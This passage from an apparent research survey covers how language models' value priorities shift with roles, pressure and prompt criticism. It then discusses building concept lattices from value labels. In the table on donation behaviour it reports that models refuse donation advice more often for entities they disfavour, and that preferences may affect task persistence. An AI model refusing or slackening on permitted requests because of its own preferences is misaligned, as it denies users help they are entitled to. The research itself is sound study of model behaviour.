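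They wrote three scenarios for each pair, one public, one professional and one personal, making 36 templates. In one, a country plans a dam or similar project that would give it control over the region but ruin ecosystems downstream, so power conflicts with universalism. Each template has eight versions. One asks neutrally what the people involved should do, two assign the model a role, one puts it under pressure, and four include praise or criticism of one of the two values. GPT-4o wrote five questions for each version, varying the details, 1,440 in total. Ten models answered all of them.

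GPT-4o also scored each reply from 1 to 6 for how much its author resembled someone guided by a given value. In a sample of 150 replies, its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another about as well (0.76). Let $S_v$ be a model's average score for value $v$ in one setting, after subtracting the model's overall average. The value's relative priority is then

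$$P_v = S_v - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{u} S_u.$$

The ten priorities always add up to zero, so one value can rise only if others fall.

### From questionnaire to dilemma

The models also rated how much they resembled the people in 40 short portraits from a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. The table shows the largest changes in relative priority that Zhang and colleagues report between the questionnaire and the neutral dilemmas.

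| Value | Average change | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a move from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities. But the questionnaire asked each model to compare the portraits with the "behavioral guidelines" from its own training, while in the dilemmas the model was advising other people. One portrait of conformity describes a person who thinks people should always follow rules, so a model that follows guidelines has an obvious reason to agree. One of the four portraits of tradition is about religious devotion, which hardly applies to a chatbot but could matter to someone it advises. Some of the shift may therefore reflect whose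 conduct the model was considering.

### Roles, pressure and criticism

The experiment with roles is better evidence because the scenario stays the same. In the dam example, the model answers once as a strategist who wants to maximise state power and once as an environmentalist. If roles matter, a value should score highest when the role favours it, lower in the neutral version, and lowest when the role favours the opposing value. This order held in 93 of the 100 model-value combinations, and the other seven were four ties and three small reversals. Scores averaged 1.68 when the role favoured the value and −0.78 when it favoured the opposing value.

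Direct instructions also changed the order of the values. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed by a single supreme principle, the chosen value came first in all 20 cases, even when it had previously come last.

This shows that models can play roles, but not that they have no default order. In the neutral replies, all ten models scored above their own average on the same six values: self-direction, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They all scored below it on the other four, with power lowest and hedonism next lowest in every model. The scenarios may account for some of this agreement. In one, pursuing power means building a dam that gives one country dominance and devastates its neighbours, which most human advisers would probably oppose too.

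Models also differ in how far a role can move them, as these two show.

| Model | Value | Role in favour | Neutral | Role against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | power | −0.42 | −1.95 | −1.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | universalism | 1.82 | 1.75 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | power | 2.42 | −1.41 | −1.91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | universalism | 2.12 | 1.92 | −2.01 |

Gemini's scores reverse completely with the role. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, expressed more universalism in roles opposed to universalism than power in roles that favoured power. Both models are among the 93% of cases with the expected order, but only Gemini's scores fit the idea that the role alone determines which values a model expresses.

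In the pressure version, the model had to choose one value over the other immediately, after a warning that any delay would cause total systemic failure. Compared with the neutral dilemmas, security rose in all ten models, by 0.58 on average, and hedonism fell in all ten, by 0.47 on average. Tradition, which had gained 0.78 between the questionnaire and the dilemmas, lost 0.54. Milder and harsher warnings produced similar changes in Qwen3-Max, with an average correlation of 0.84. But an emergency is a good reason to care more about security, so a model with a stable outlook might answer the same way.

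Criticising a value in the prompt also did not always turn the models against it. Zhang and colleagues asked ten models to analyse the view that a given value can cause harm, and had GPT-4o rate the replies from −2 (rejecting the value) to +2 (defending it). All ten were critical on balance of stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition. None was critical on balance of self-direction or universalism, and security and benevolence drew criticism on balance from only five models each. Replies about power and conformity averaged slightly below zero even when the prompt presented arguments in favour of those values.

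Some of these limits may come from *instruction tuning*, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after this training. The model already followed roles before tuning, but its rating for power under criticism was −0.67, compared with −1.35 after. Pressure raised the power rating by 2.97 before tuning and by only 0.77 after. This is a large difference, but it comes from a single pair of models.

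### Stated and revealed preferences

If a model has a single hierarchy, the values it says it prefers should match the ones it favours in dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues compared these *stated* and *revealed* preferences in 24 models in January 2026, using the dilemmas and 16 values from AIRiskDilemmas. For stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values it preferred, without giving a scenario. In some tests the model had to choose one, and in others it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

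| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same model can therefore look inconsistent or fairly consistent depending on which answers it is allowed to give. When models could answer neutrally, between 48.2% and 100% of their stated answers were neutral. Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the rankings, which removes comparisons where a forced choice would have been little better than a guess. This probably explains the rise in the second row.

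The fall in the third row is harder to interpret. With neutral answers allowed, many of the revealed rankings are based on very few choices, so a correlation near zero may just be noise and isn't good evidence that the models' values reversed. But "depends" may also be the right answer to many of these dilemmas. If so, much of the detail in a complete ranking of 16 values comes from forcing the models to choose.

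Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt and repeated the dilemmas. A few models then matched their ranking better, but many matched it worse, including the Claude models. The difference between the tasks may explain the apparent conflict with the 20 successes out of 20 for a single supreme principle. A model can easily put one named value first in any dilemma that involves it, but to follow a ranking of 16 it has to work out which values are at stake and compare their positions.

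A similar gap appears in games with payoffs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates models' preferences from their answers and uses them to predict the final round of each game, where the model has no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from the outcomes most consistently for the model's own payoff.

### Response length

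Even the length of a reply can matter. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, studied five families of small models, each before and after alignment training. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas and a list of 301 values. For short replies, each model chose one of two actions, and the researchers inferred its preferences with TrueSkill, a relative of Elo designed for teams, since each action has several values behind it. For long replies, the model gave 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value's score was

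$$w_v = -\frac{1}{|R_v|}\sum_{r \in R_v} \frac{i_v(r)}{k},$$

where $R_v$ is the set of replies that mention value $v$, $i_v(r)$ is the position of the first argument that does so, and $k$ is the number of arguments. A value that first appears in the second of ten arguments in one reply and the fourth of ten in another scores −0.3.

Nair and Wang describe the correlation between short and long replies as weak at every length. Preferences from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with preferences from 5. Alignment training helped only modestly.

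The two measures would differ somewhat even for a perfectly consistent model. One gives the highest possible score to a value that appears in a single long reply, as its first argument, while TrueSkill gives a high rating only after repeated wins. The models were also inconsistent at a fixed length. OLMo-7B, for example, showed poor agreement across ten samples of the same replies. This noise limits the correlation between the measures. If half of the variation in each is noise, their correlation will be only about 0.5, even if the underlying preferences are identical. None of the models had more than 10 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

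One of their examples matters more for a lattice than the correlations do. Qwen2-7B preferred respect and trust to avoiding conflict, and when it argued for avoiding conflict in a long reply, it added counter-arguments based on respect and trust. A labeller would probably record all three values, and replies like this would support the rule "avoiding conflict implies respect". A short reply might mention only avoiding conflict and break the rule. Because values are more likely to appear together in longer replies, an analyst should compare models using replies of similar length.

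### Consistent preferences in five models

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found much more consistency. It tested five leading models' preferences among 72 entities to which a user might donate. The researchers asked each model to choose between the entities in all 2,556 pairs, five times per pair, and converted the choices into Elo ratings. They also had the models rank 36 of the entities directly. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 in every model.

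The researchers then looked for the same preferences in separate conversations.

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to support | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Division of a $100,000 donation | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusal to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities; correlation of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions that earn a donation | Higher for preferred entities in two models, lower in one, no clear relation in two |
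| Success on multi-step tasks that earn a donation | No significant difference in any model |

The models did all this without instructions to act on their preferences. Some of the agreement is unsurprising, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?" are nearly the same question. The refusals are stronger evidence, since nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing.

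The preferences had little effect on how well the models worked. Two models did better for preferred entities, but one of them improved only from 88.9% to 89.5% accuracy on the reading questions. The multi-step tasks compared only each model's five favourite and five least favourite entities, and Slama and colleagues warn that these tasks could have missed a small effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a multi-step task depends on who receives the donation, so preferences may affect effort even where they don't affect success.

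These preferences are between entities and may involve many values at once, so they don't establish a hierarchy of values. But they are evidence against the strong claim that a model's preferences exist only for the length of a prompt. The preference for growth over care that Chen and colleagues found in Reddit dilemmas was similarly stable. It held across forums about careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives, and about 92.5% of choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

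### A stable centre with variation around it

People's priorities also change with the situation. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave a Schwartz questionnaire to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and asked them to rank the values that mattered in particular situations. The questionnaires predicted which of two values a person would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and rights (0.201 to 0.153), but not in choices about one's own life (0.115 to 0.361). A language model translated people's answers into Schwartz's ten values, and its mistakes may have lowered the 53%. If people have values despite this poor match between questionnaire and dilemma, a similar mismatch in models isn't enough to show that they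 lack values.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) separates a person's underlying hierarchy, which usually changes only over years, from the priorities that a particular moment brings out. *Do LLMs Have Values?* applies a similar idea to models, representing each of 106 models as a cloud of answers to 150,000 queries, and finds that the clouds have stable centres. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the people in any national sample. This comparison favours the models because one person's repeated answers would also vary less than answers from a whole country.

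A stable mechanism inside the model could also produce changing priorities. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B and found a direction that tracks which tasks a model prefers as its prompt changes. According to a summary from MATS, an AI safety research programme, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant also predicts the choices of an evil persona with roughly opposite preferences. The personas seem to represent their preferences in the same way, even though the preferences differ.

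The evidence therefore fits a default order that roles and circumstances can change, more easily in some models than in others. Anyone who reports a model's value hierarchy should state the conditions under which they found it.

### Rules that hold in every condition

Most of this dispute is about which values take priority, and a lattice can stay the same when priorities appear to change, because extra copies of a reply don't alter it. A model might give the six invented replies in two situations, adding 100 honest, cautious replies like r1 in the first and 100 merely warm ones like r5 in the second. A ranking of honesty and warmth by frequency would reverse between the two, but the concepts and rules would be the same. The experiments on roles and pressure measured how strongly models expressed each value, so they don't show whether implications between values also change.

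To find out, an analyst could build a separate table for each condition, or use the condition as the third dimension of a triadic context, and then sort the rules by where they hold. Felde and Stumme describe a way to do this with a second formal context whose objects are the implications themselves:

$$(R \to S)\; I\; c \iff R \to S \text{ holds in } K_c,$$

where $K_c$ is the table for condition $c$. Suppose a model answers the same six prompts without a role, as a doctor and as a salesperson, and its replies without a role are r1 to r6. The numbers in brackets give the support.

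| Rule | No role | Doctor | Salesperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| caution → honesty | holds (2) | holds (5) | holds (0) |
| honesty, warmth → autonomy | holds (1) | fails | holds (2) |
| autonomy → honesty | fails | holds (3) | fails |

In the lattice of these rules, "caution implies honesty" is at the bottom because it holds in all three conditions. The other two rules are above it on separate branches.

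However, the salesperson never expressed caution, so the rule holds there only because no reply could break it. This could happen often with roles, since a role opposed to a value may keep that value out of the replies altogether. The analyst should count a rule as holding in every condition only if its premise occurs in each one. Limiting exceptions to about 1% would then take about 300 replies per condition, or 2,400 across eight conditions.

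A triadic context needs the same objects in every condition. This works for roles, but pressure questions have their own wording and different topics need different prompts. For such cases, Felde and Stumme allow a family of tables that share attributes but have different objects. The test for rules that hold in every condition works the same way.

The replies from Conflict-driven Value Probing would be a natural starting point, because they already cover eight versions of each scenario. But GPT-4o scored each reply only for the two values in conflict, which leaves eight of the ten cells in every row unknown. Someone would first have to label every reply for all ten values.

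## What has the method recovered from text and behaviour?

No one has yet labelled a large set of replies for a full list of values, so the best evidence about how a value lattice would perform comes from other subjects. Researchers have built concept lattices from the nouns in travel guides, students' notes on a short story, a patient's opinions of her family, and information about animals from an older language model. Any table yields a lattice, so the test is whether each lattice matched something the researchers knew independently.

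### Hierarchies of nouns

Cimiano, Hotho and Staab (2005) made the most thorough comparison in *Learning Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora using Formal Concept Analysis*, where they set out to build hierarchies of tourism and finance terms automatically. Their objects were nouns, and their attributes were the verbs that occur with them. In their small example, people book hotels, apartments, cars, bikes, excursions and trips. They also rent the apartments, cars and bikes, drive the cars and bikes, and ride only the bikes. In the lattice, each of these groups lies inside the one before it. The smaller groups are roughly "things to rent", "vehicles" and "two-wheeled vehicles", although none of these names appears in the table of nouns and verbs.

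The real tourism table came from 118 million words of travel websites and general English, and the real finance table came from 185 million words of Reuters news. The tourism table had 9,738 attributes and the finance table had 21,542, and about 98% or more of the cells were empty. A noun got a cross for a verb if it made up more than a set share of the nouns used with that verb. For tourism, a cut-off of one in 200 worked best.

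Cimiano and colleagues compared the results with hierarchies that people had built by hand, with 293 concepts for tourism and 1,223 for finance. They matched each group of nouns in one hierarchy with the most similar group in the other. If $L$ is the set of groups in the learned hierarchy and $H$ is the set of groups in the hand-built one, the scores are essentially

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{A \in L} \max_{B \in H} \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{B \in H} \max_{A \in L} \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

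Suppose the learned hierarchy has no group for things people ride. Then the best match for "two-wheeled vehicles", which contains only bikes, is the group of cars and bikes. The two groups share one noun out of two, so this match counts as 0.5.

The researchers ran four clustering methods on the same data. Three start with single nouns and repeatedly merge the two most similar clusters, but each measures similarity differently. The fourth starts with all the nouns and repeatedly splits clusters in two with k-means. The scores are percentages.

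| Method | Tourism: precision | Tourism: recall | Tourism: F1 | Finance: precision | Finance: recall | Finance: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept lattice | 29 | 65 | 41 | 30 | 37 | 33 |
| Merging, complete linkage | 35 | 32 | 33 | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| Merging, average linkage | 35 | 31 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 27 |
| Merging, single linkage | 35 | 29 | 31 | 25 | 22 | 24 |
| Splitting with k-means | 33 | 29 | 31 | 34 | 22 | 27 |

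The lattice had the best F1 score in both domains, mainly because of its recall. It also had many more groups than the clusterings, and extra groups can raise recall but never lower it. With stricter cut-offs, all the methods produced hierarchies of similar size, and the lattice still came first. On a score that also counts how many of the reference terms each hierarchy covers, the lattice led the best clustering by 3.5 to 4.5 points in finance but by only 0.7 to 1.0 in tourism. The researchers ran no significance test, so the tourism lead could be due to chance.

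This is a modest success for lattices. Precision was about 30%, so a typical group in the learned hierarchy shared less than a third of its nouns with the nearest hand-built group. A value lattice of that quality might give an analyst ideas, but it would be a poor basis for claims about a particular model.

Cimiano and colleagues also tried to fill in crosses that the text might have missed, by finding pairs of nouns that were each other's closest match and giving each noun the other's attributes. This made the hierarchies worse in both domains with every similarity measure that produced such pairs. A study that copies crosses between similar replies to repair a table of value labels would need to test the effect first.

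### Word categories

Maeda, Torii and Hidaka (2024), in *Decomposing Co-occurrence Matrices into Interpretable Components as Formal Concepts*, looked for ordinary categories such as countries or religious buildings. Their table had the 10,000 most frequent words of English Wikipedia as both objects and attributes. Each of its 100 million cells held a number showing how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

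$$\text{PPMI}(w,c) = \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}\right).$$

The algorithm starts with two *seed* words instead of computing the whole lattice. It finds the three context words most strongly associated with both seeds and uses the weakest of these associations as a cut-off. It then collects every word whose association with each of the three context words reaches the cut-off. Starting from "large" and "huge", it found the context words "sums", "amounts" and "quantities", and added "enormous" and "vast" to the group. Starting from "large" and "small", it added no words, and one of the three context words was "intestine".

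Maeda and colleagues tested the method on four sets of categories, two from earlier research and two of their own. They compared it with a simpler method that takes the words most similar to the seeds overall. The scores are again in per cent.

| Test set | Precision, formal concepts | Precision, similarity | Recall, formal concepts | Recall, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battig (53 categories) | 51 | 37 | 64 | 51 |
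| BLESS (17 categories) | 58 | 51 | 67 | 58 |
| Series | 63 | 54 | 77 | 68 |
| Syntactic | 57 | 54 | 56 | 55 |

Formal concepts did better in every comparison, but the test favoured them. For each category, the researchers tried every pair of its words as seeds, kept the pair that gave their own method the most correct words, and used the same pair for the simpler method. The scores therefore show that there is often a formal concept close to each category, but choosing the seeds this way requires already knowing the category. Likewise, an analyst who expects a model to have a "good doctor" manner could find a concept that fits without showing that it stands out from the others in the lattice.

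The cut-off also varied by seed pair. It was 3.95 for "large" and "huge" but 2.85 for "church", "temple" and "mosque". Each group is a formal concept of a table converted with a different cut-off, so the groups don't belong to a single lattice and the method doesn't order them.

The word "tie" appeared in three separate concepts, one with clothes, one with sports teams and one with ropes and cables. This result does carry over well to values, because a value label can also have several senses. Huang and colleagues, for example, found different forms of autonomy in healthcare and at work. A lattice could separate such uses if the table included labels for both settings.

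Maeda and colleagues built one complete lattice, from 24 invented sentences with 17 different words. They wrote the sentences so that "king", "queen", "man", "woman" and their plurals would differ in exactly three ways: royal or common, masculine or feminine, singular or plural. The lattice had 28 concepts, with "king" at the point where royal, masculine and singular meet. This shows the method recovering a known structure, but it is not a discovery about English, since the researchers put the pattern in the sentences.

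### Labelled notes and tweets

Value labels on model replies are more like tags on short texts than word counts. *Assessing Semantic Annotation Activities with Formal Concept Analysis* (Cigarrán-Recuero, Gayoso-Cabada and colleagues, 2014) describes a table of such tags. Students wrote 75 notes on Jorge Luis Borges's short story *The Library of Babel* and tagged them with categories from a list written by their teachers. The list had about 14 specific categories, such as "Library", "Universe" and "Word Meanings", grouped under broader ones. In the table, the notes were the objects and the categories were the attributes.

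The teachers used the lattice to see how the students had applied the list. "Library" and "Universe" occurred together in 5% of the notes, which the teachers took as a sign of good interpretation, since the library in the story stands for the universe. "Library" and "Present" occurred together in 4%. When the teachers read those notes, they found that one student had written them all and had misunderstood the story. Five categories, including "Devil" and "Future", had no notes. The teachers warned the student and revised the list.

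These percentages represent very few notes, since 4% of 75 is three. The only checks were the teachers' own reading and an informal survey of experts who had used the tool. Even so, the lattice was useful because it led people to the labelled notes they most needed to read. It revealed more about the people who applied the labels than about Borges. A lattice of value labels could be just as useful for detecting labelling habits, such as marking "caution" whenever a reply mentions a doctor.

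Borrego Díaz and Galán Páez (2014) come closer to studying attitudes in *Discovering New Sentiments from the Social Web*. They built a lattice from WordNet, a database of English words, with words as objects and sets of synonyms as attributes. They kept the part that contained emotionally charged words, then placed about 11,500 tweets in it according to the words in each tweet. They repeated this with three published lists of charged words.

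| Word list | Words in the list | Tweets with a charged word | Fitted an existing concept | Ambiguous | Formed a new concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Liu's lexicon | 6,800 | 2,950 | 2,000 | 800 | 150 |
| SentiWordNet | 39,000 | 6,350 | 900 | 5,000 | 450 |
| AFINN-111 | 2,500 | 3,900 | 2,800 | 1,000 | 100 |

Borrego Díaz and Galán Páez found that 72% of the tweets containing a charged word fitted an existing concept with AFINN-111, compared with 14% with SentiWordNet. They chose AFINN-111 and applied it to about 15,000 tweets on Syria from six hours in May 2013. They regard the new concepts as possible new sentiments, but they didn't ask people whether the tweets expressed anything new. A new concept might only mean that a tweet contained an unusual pair of words. The order of the lattice also came from WordNet, so it reflects how English words are related rather than what the people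 tweeting felt.

### One person's outlook

The nearest precedent for working out someone's outlook from a table is the *repertory grid*, used in psychotherapy. A patient rates important people in their life on pairs of opposites, such as "aggressive" and "peaceful". From the ratings, the therapist hopes to learn how the patient sees people and which qualities the patient thinks go together.

In *Comparison between Principal Component Analysis and Formal Concept Analysis of Repertory-Grids*, Spangenberg and Wolff analysed the grid of a 24-year-old woman with bulimia. She rated nine figures, including herself, her ideal, her parents and a former partner, from 1 to 6 on eight pairs of opposites. A rating of 1 or 2 became a cross for the first word of the pair, a 5 or 6 became a cross for the second, and a 3 or 4 gave no cross. This produced a table of nine objects and 16 attributes.

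The lattice showed that whenever she considered someone light-hearted, she also considered them open-hearted, uncompromising and resolute. She described only her father, her grandfather and herself as aggressive, while her ideal was peaceful and light-hearted. This contrast between a person's ideal and her view of herself is the closest any of these studies comes to values.

Spangenberg and Wolff also drew the grid with principal component analysis, using the first two axes, which captured 47% and 31% of the variation. Both diagrams divided the nine figures into the same three groups. But in the two-axis picture, the patient appeared to see herself as vacillating, although she had marked herself as uncompromising. Her mother and grandfather also appeared to differ greatly on "performance-oriented" versus "enjoying", although she had given them the same mark.

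The lattice did not distinguish the patient's two sisters. They had identical crosses, even though the patient had given the younger one more extreme marks on every pair. A finer conversion of the marks kept all the information but produced a lattice with 55 concepts, which is a lot for nine people.

All these errors are differences from the patient's own marks. The study shows that a lattice can reproduce a small table more accurately than a two-axis picture can, which follows from how the two methods work. It doesn't show that a therapist learned anything true about the patient from the lattice that wasn't in the table, such as how she would behave towards her father or respond to treatment.

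Later work went a little further. *Die Repertory-Grid-Technik als Instrument der Psychotherapie* (a German book, 2000) followed one patient's therapy using several ways of analysing grids, including formal concept analysis, and compared the results with psychological tests and other instruments. This is the right kind of comparison, but one patient provides little evidence. *Refining Constructivist Assessment* (Romaioli and Spoto, 2021) shows how to use formal concept analysis to calculate the main traditional measures for grids of yes/no judgements. This makes it easier for therapists to switch methods, but agreement with the old measures doesn't show that either set describes the patient correctly.

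Tests of knowledge are much easier to check than a labeller's judgement of whether a reply is cautious, because they have an answer key. *Knowledge space theory*, a branch of mathematical psychology, uses closely related mathematics to describe which problems a student can solve. If everyone who can do long division can also subtract, then a table of the problems each student failed contains the implication "fails subtraction → fails long division". A teacher who doubts this rule can give both problems to more students and mark their answers.

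### Fill-in prompts for a language model

Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, built lattices from the knowledge in BERT, a 2018 language model, and several of its variants. BERT is a *masked* language model, trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Xiong and Staab argue that this training makes it learn something like a formal context. A model trained on many sentences about eagles flying and hunting should give these verbs a high probability in a sentence about eagles, even if its training text never defined "raptor".

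To extract the table, they wrote sentences with two blanks, one for the object and one for the attribute, as in "The ___ is an animal that can ___". They filled in one blank and recorded the model's probability for each candidate in the other. For the animals, they had to fill in the behaviour and read off the animals, because many behaviours were longer than the single token that BERT predicts for a blank. This may favour common animals, since "dog" is a likely word in many sentences whether or not it fits.

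The wording of the prompt also affects the probabilities, so Xiong and Staab used three prompts for each subject. This gives a triadic context with the prompts as conditions, which they reduced to an ordinary table by taking either the average or the highest of the three probabilities. With $p_{g,m}$ as the resulting figure for object $g$ and attribute $m$, the cell gets a cross when

$$\frac{\log p_{g,m} - \min \log p}{\max \log p - \min \log p} > \alpha,$$

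where the minimum and maximum are taken over the whole table. A cut-off $\alpha$ of about 0.6 worked best. Suppose the probabilities in a table range from one in ten million to one in ten. A cell with a probability of one in a thousand then scores 0.67 and gets a cross, while one with a probability of one in ten thousand scores 0.5 and doesn't. A cross can therefore stand for something that the model considers very unlikely in absolute terms.

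The researchers tested the method on three tables with known answers: official languages from Wikidata, animal behaviours they curated themselves, and symptoms from a public dataset. For each concept, they checked whether the model's probabilities correctly identified the objects that belonged to it. The table below gives the best F1 scores for their method and for a simpler one that compares the model's internal vectors for the object and the attribute. The last column gives the approximate score for answering "yes" every time, assuming each concept has just one attribute.

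| Subject | Objects × attributes | Cells with a cross | Best F1, probabilities | Best F1, vectors | F1, always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions and official languages | 165 × 45 | 2.6% | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Animals and behaviours | 354 × 25 | 40.3% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Diseases and symptoms | 122 × 33 | 6.8% | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The results for languages and diseases are clearly better than guessing. The disease results depended on BioBERT, a BERT variant trained on biomedical text, while the general models scored 0.1 or less. The method therefore recovers only what a model has learned from its training text.

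The animal scores are less impressive than they look. Always answering "yes" would score nearly as well if each concept had one behaviour, because 40% of the cells have crosses. Concepts with several behaviours have fewer members and are harder to guess, so the true margin over always answering "yes" could be larger. However, the simpler method also reached 0.63 with BioBERT, slightly ahead of the probabilities from the same model.

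Xiong and Staab also scored how high the correct answers ranked, using the *mean reciprocal rank*. A correct answer counts as 1 if it comes first, ½ if it comes second, ⅓ if it comes third, and so on. The best score was 0.84 for languages, with the correct language first 75% of the time, but only about 0.2 for animals. Xiong and Staab suggest that BERT's training text contained more about official languages, since it included Wikipedia.

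The score itself may explain some of the gap. Most regions have one official language, while an animal has about ten of the 25 behaviours, and these can't all come first. If correct behaviours compete with one another for places, even a perfect ranking gives an animal with ten of them an average of only

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{10}\right) \approx 0.29.$$

Given that ceiling, 0.2 is less bad than it seems. But the same arithmetic makes the language result less relevant to values, because a table with little more than one cross per row is almost a plain list, with few overlapping concepts. Model replies often express several values at once, so a table of ten broad values would probably look more like the table of animals, where the evidence is weakest.

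Using the average or the highest probability also affected the results. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the F1 score for languages was 0.25 with the average and 0.70 with the highest. Someone who didn't already know the official languages couldn't have told which of the two tables to trust.

The method found groups without common names, such as the regions where German and French are both official languages, which include Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. But the scores measure only crosses and membership of concepts, not whether the implications in the recovered table match those in the correct one, which an analyst of values would most want to know.

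BERT is tiny by current standards, and today's chatbots surely contain more information about animals. Unlike BERT, they predict each word only from the text before it, so the blank would have to come at the end of the prompt. Xiong's later work on the Lattice Representation Hypothesis reads the activations of newer models instead of using fill-in prompts, but it also studies ordinary concepts. A fill-in prompt about values, such as "A good doctor is always ___", would mainly show what the training text associates with good doctors. To find out whether a model is honest when it gives medical advice, an analyst still has to collect examples of that advice.

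### What nobody seems to have tried

No one appears to have published a concept lattice built from value labels on a language model's replies, from a model's moral judgements or from its results on safety tests. Existing studies each cover only part of the problem. The study of students' notes is closest in form, the study of the patient's grid is closest in subject, and the BERT study examines the system most like current language models. The studies of the patient and the tweets come closest to dealing with attitudes, but their checks are among the weakest.

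A study of values would need something to compare its lattice with. Cimiano and colleagues compared their results with hand-built hierarchies for tourism and finance, but no hand-built hierarchy exists for a model's values. A developer's written principles describe the model the developer wanted, which may differ from the model it produced.

An analyst could avoid this problem by instructing a model to follow known rules, much as Maeda and colleagues built a known answer into their invented sentences. The instructions might tell the model to give warnings only when it is also frank about the facts, and to leave the decision to the user whenever it is both frank and kind. These are the two rules in the canonical basis of the six invented replies. The model would then answer a few thousand varied prompts, and a labeller who hadn't seen the instructions would mark the values in each reply.

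The analyst would check whether both planted rules appeared among the implications, or at least among the rules with confidence close to 1, and how many other rules appeared with them. A second set of replies, from the same model without the instructions, would show which rules it follows anyway. The analyst would also need to read a sample of the replies, because a missing rule could mean that the model had not followed its instructions.

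If the lattice missed rules that the model was clearly following, we would have little reason to trust it on a model whose rules we don't know. Finding those rules would be encouraging but less decisive, because rules that a model follows on instruction are probably tidier than any it picked up in training.

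## Does the lattice describe the model or the table?

Every yes/no table has a concept lattice, and nearly every such table has rules, so an analyst who finds rules in a table of value labels can mistake an effect of the labels, the prompts or chance for a fact about the model. This is the main objection to treating a lattice as a discovery, and answering it requires evidence beyond the lattice.

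### A lattice from shuffled replies

We can change the table of six invented replies by replacing caution with warmth in r1 and warmth with caution in r5. Each reply still has the same number of values, and each value still occurs in the same number of replies.

| Reply | honesty | caution | autonomy | warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | × | | | × |
| r2 | × | × | × | |
| r3 | × | | × | |
| r4 | | | × | × |
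| r5 | | × | | |
| r6 | × | | × | × |

The shuffled table has 11 concepts, one more than the original. Both original rules fail, but new ones replace them: honesty and caution together imply autonomy, and caution and autonomy together imply honesty. Someone who saw only this table could plausibly describe a model that gives frank warnings only when it leaves the decision to the user.

Tossing coins works nearly as well. Suppose each of the 24 cells gets a cross with probability $q = 13/24$, the share of cells that had one originally. The average number of concepts is then

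$$\sum_{a=0}^{6}\sum_{b=0}^{4}\binom{6}{a}\binom{4}{b}\,q^{ab}\,(1-q^a)^{4-b}\,(1-q^b)^{6-a} \approx 8.2,$$

where $0^0$ counts as 1. Each term covers the possible concepts with $a$ replies and $b$ values. The factor $q^{ab}$ is the chance that the block of crosses has no gaps, and the last two factors are the chance that no other value or reply extends it. Sakurai (2021), in *On formal concepts of random formal contexts*, derives a similar formula for tables in which the number of rows is also random. He proves that when every choice is a fair coin toss, the average eventually grows faster than any polynomial in the combined number of rows and columns. A lattice with thousands of concepts is therefore no better as evidence than one with ten.

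### Merged and split values

The analyst also chooses the list of values, and this choice can change the lattice even when the replies stay the same. The lattice changes if the analyst replaces caution and warmth with a single value, care, and gives a reply a cross for care if it had one for either. It also changes if the analyst divides honesty into accuracy and candour, and the labeller finds accuracy in r1, r3 and r6 and candour in r2 and r3.

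| List of values | Concepts | Basis rules with at least one supporting reply |
|---|---|---|
| honesty, caution, autonomy, warmth | 10 | caution → honesty; honesty, warmth → autonomy |
| honesty, care, autonomy | 8 | none |
| accuracy, candour, caution, autonomy, warmth | 13 | candour → autonomy; caution, autonomy → candour; accuracy, warmth → autonomy |

With a list of three values, all eight combinations are intents, so no implications hold between the values. With five, caution no longer implies anything by itself, because one cautious reply is accurate and the other is candid. None of these lists is wrong. A rule that holds under several reasonable lists is more likely to reflect the replies. If a rule depends on a particular merger, the report should say so. This matters for real data because Anthropic also merged values by hand.

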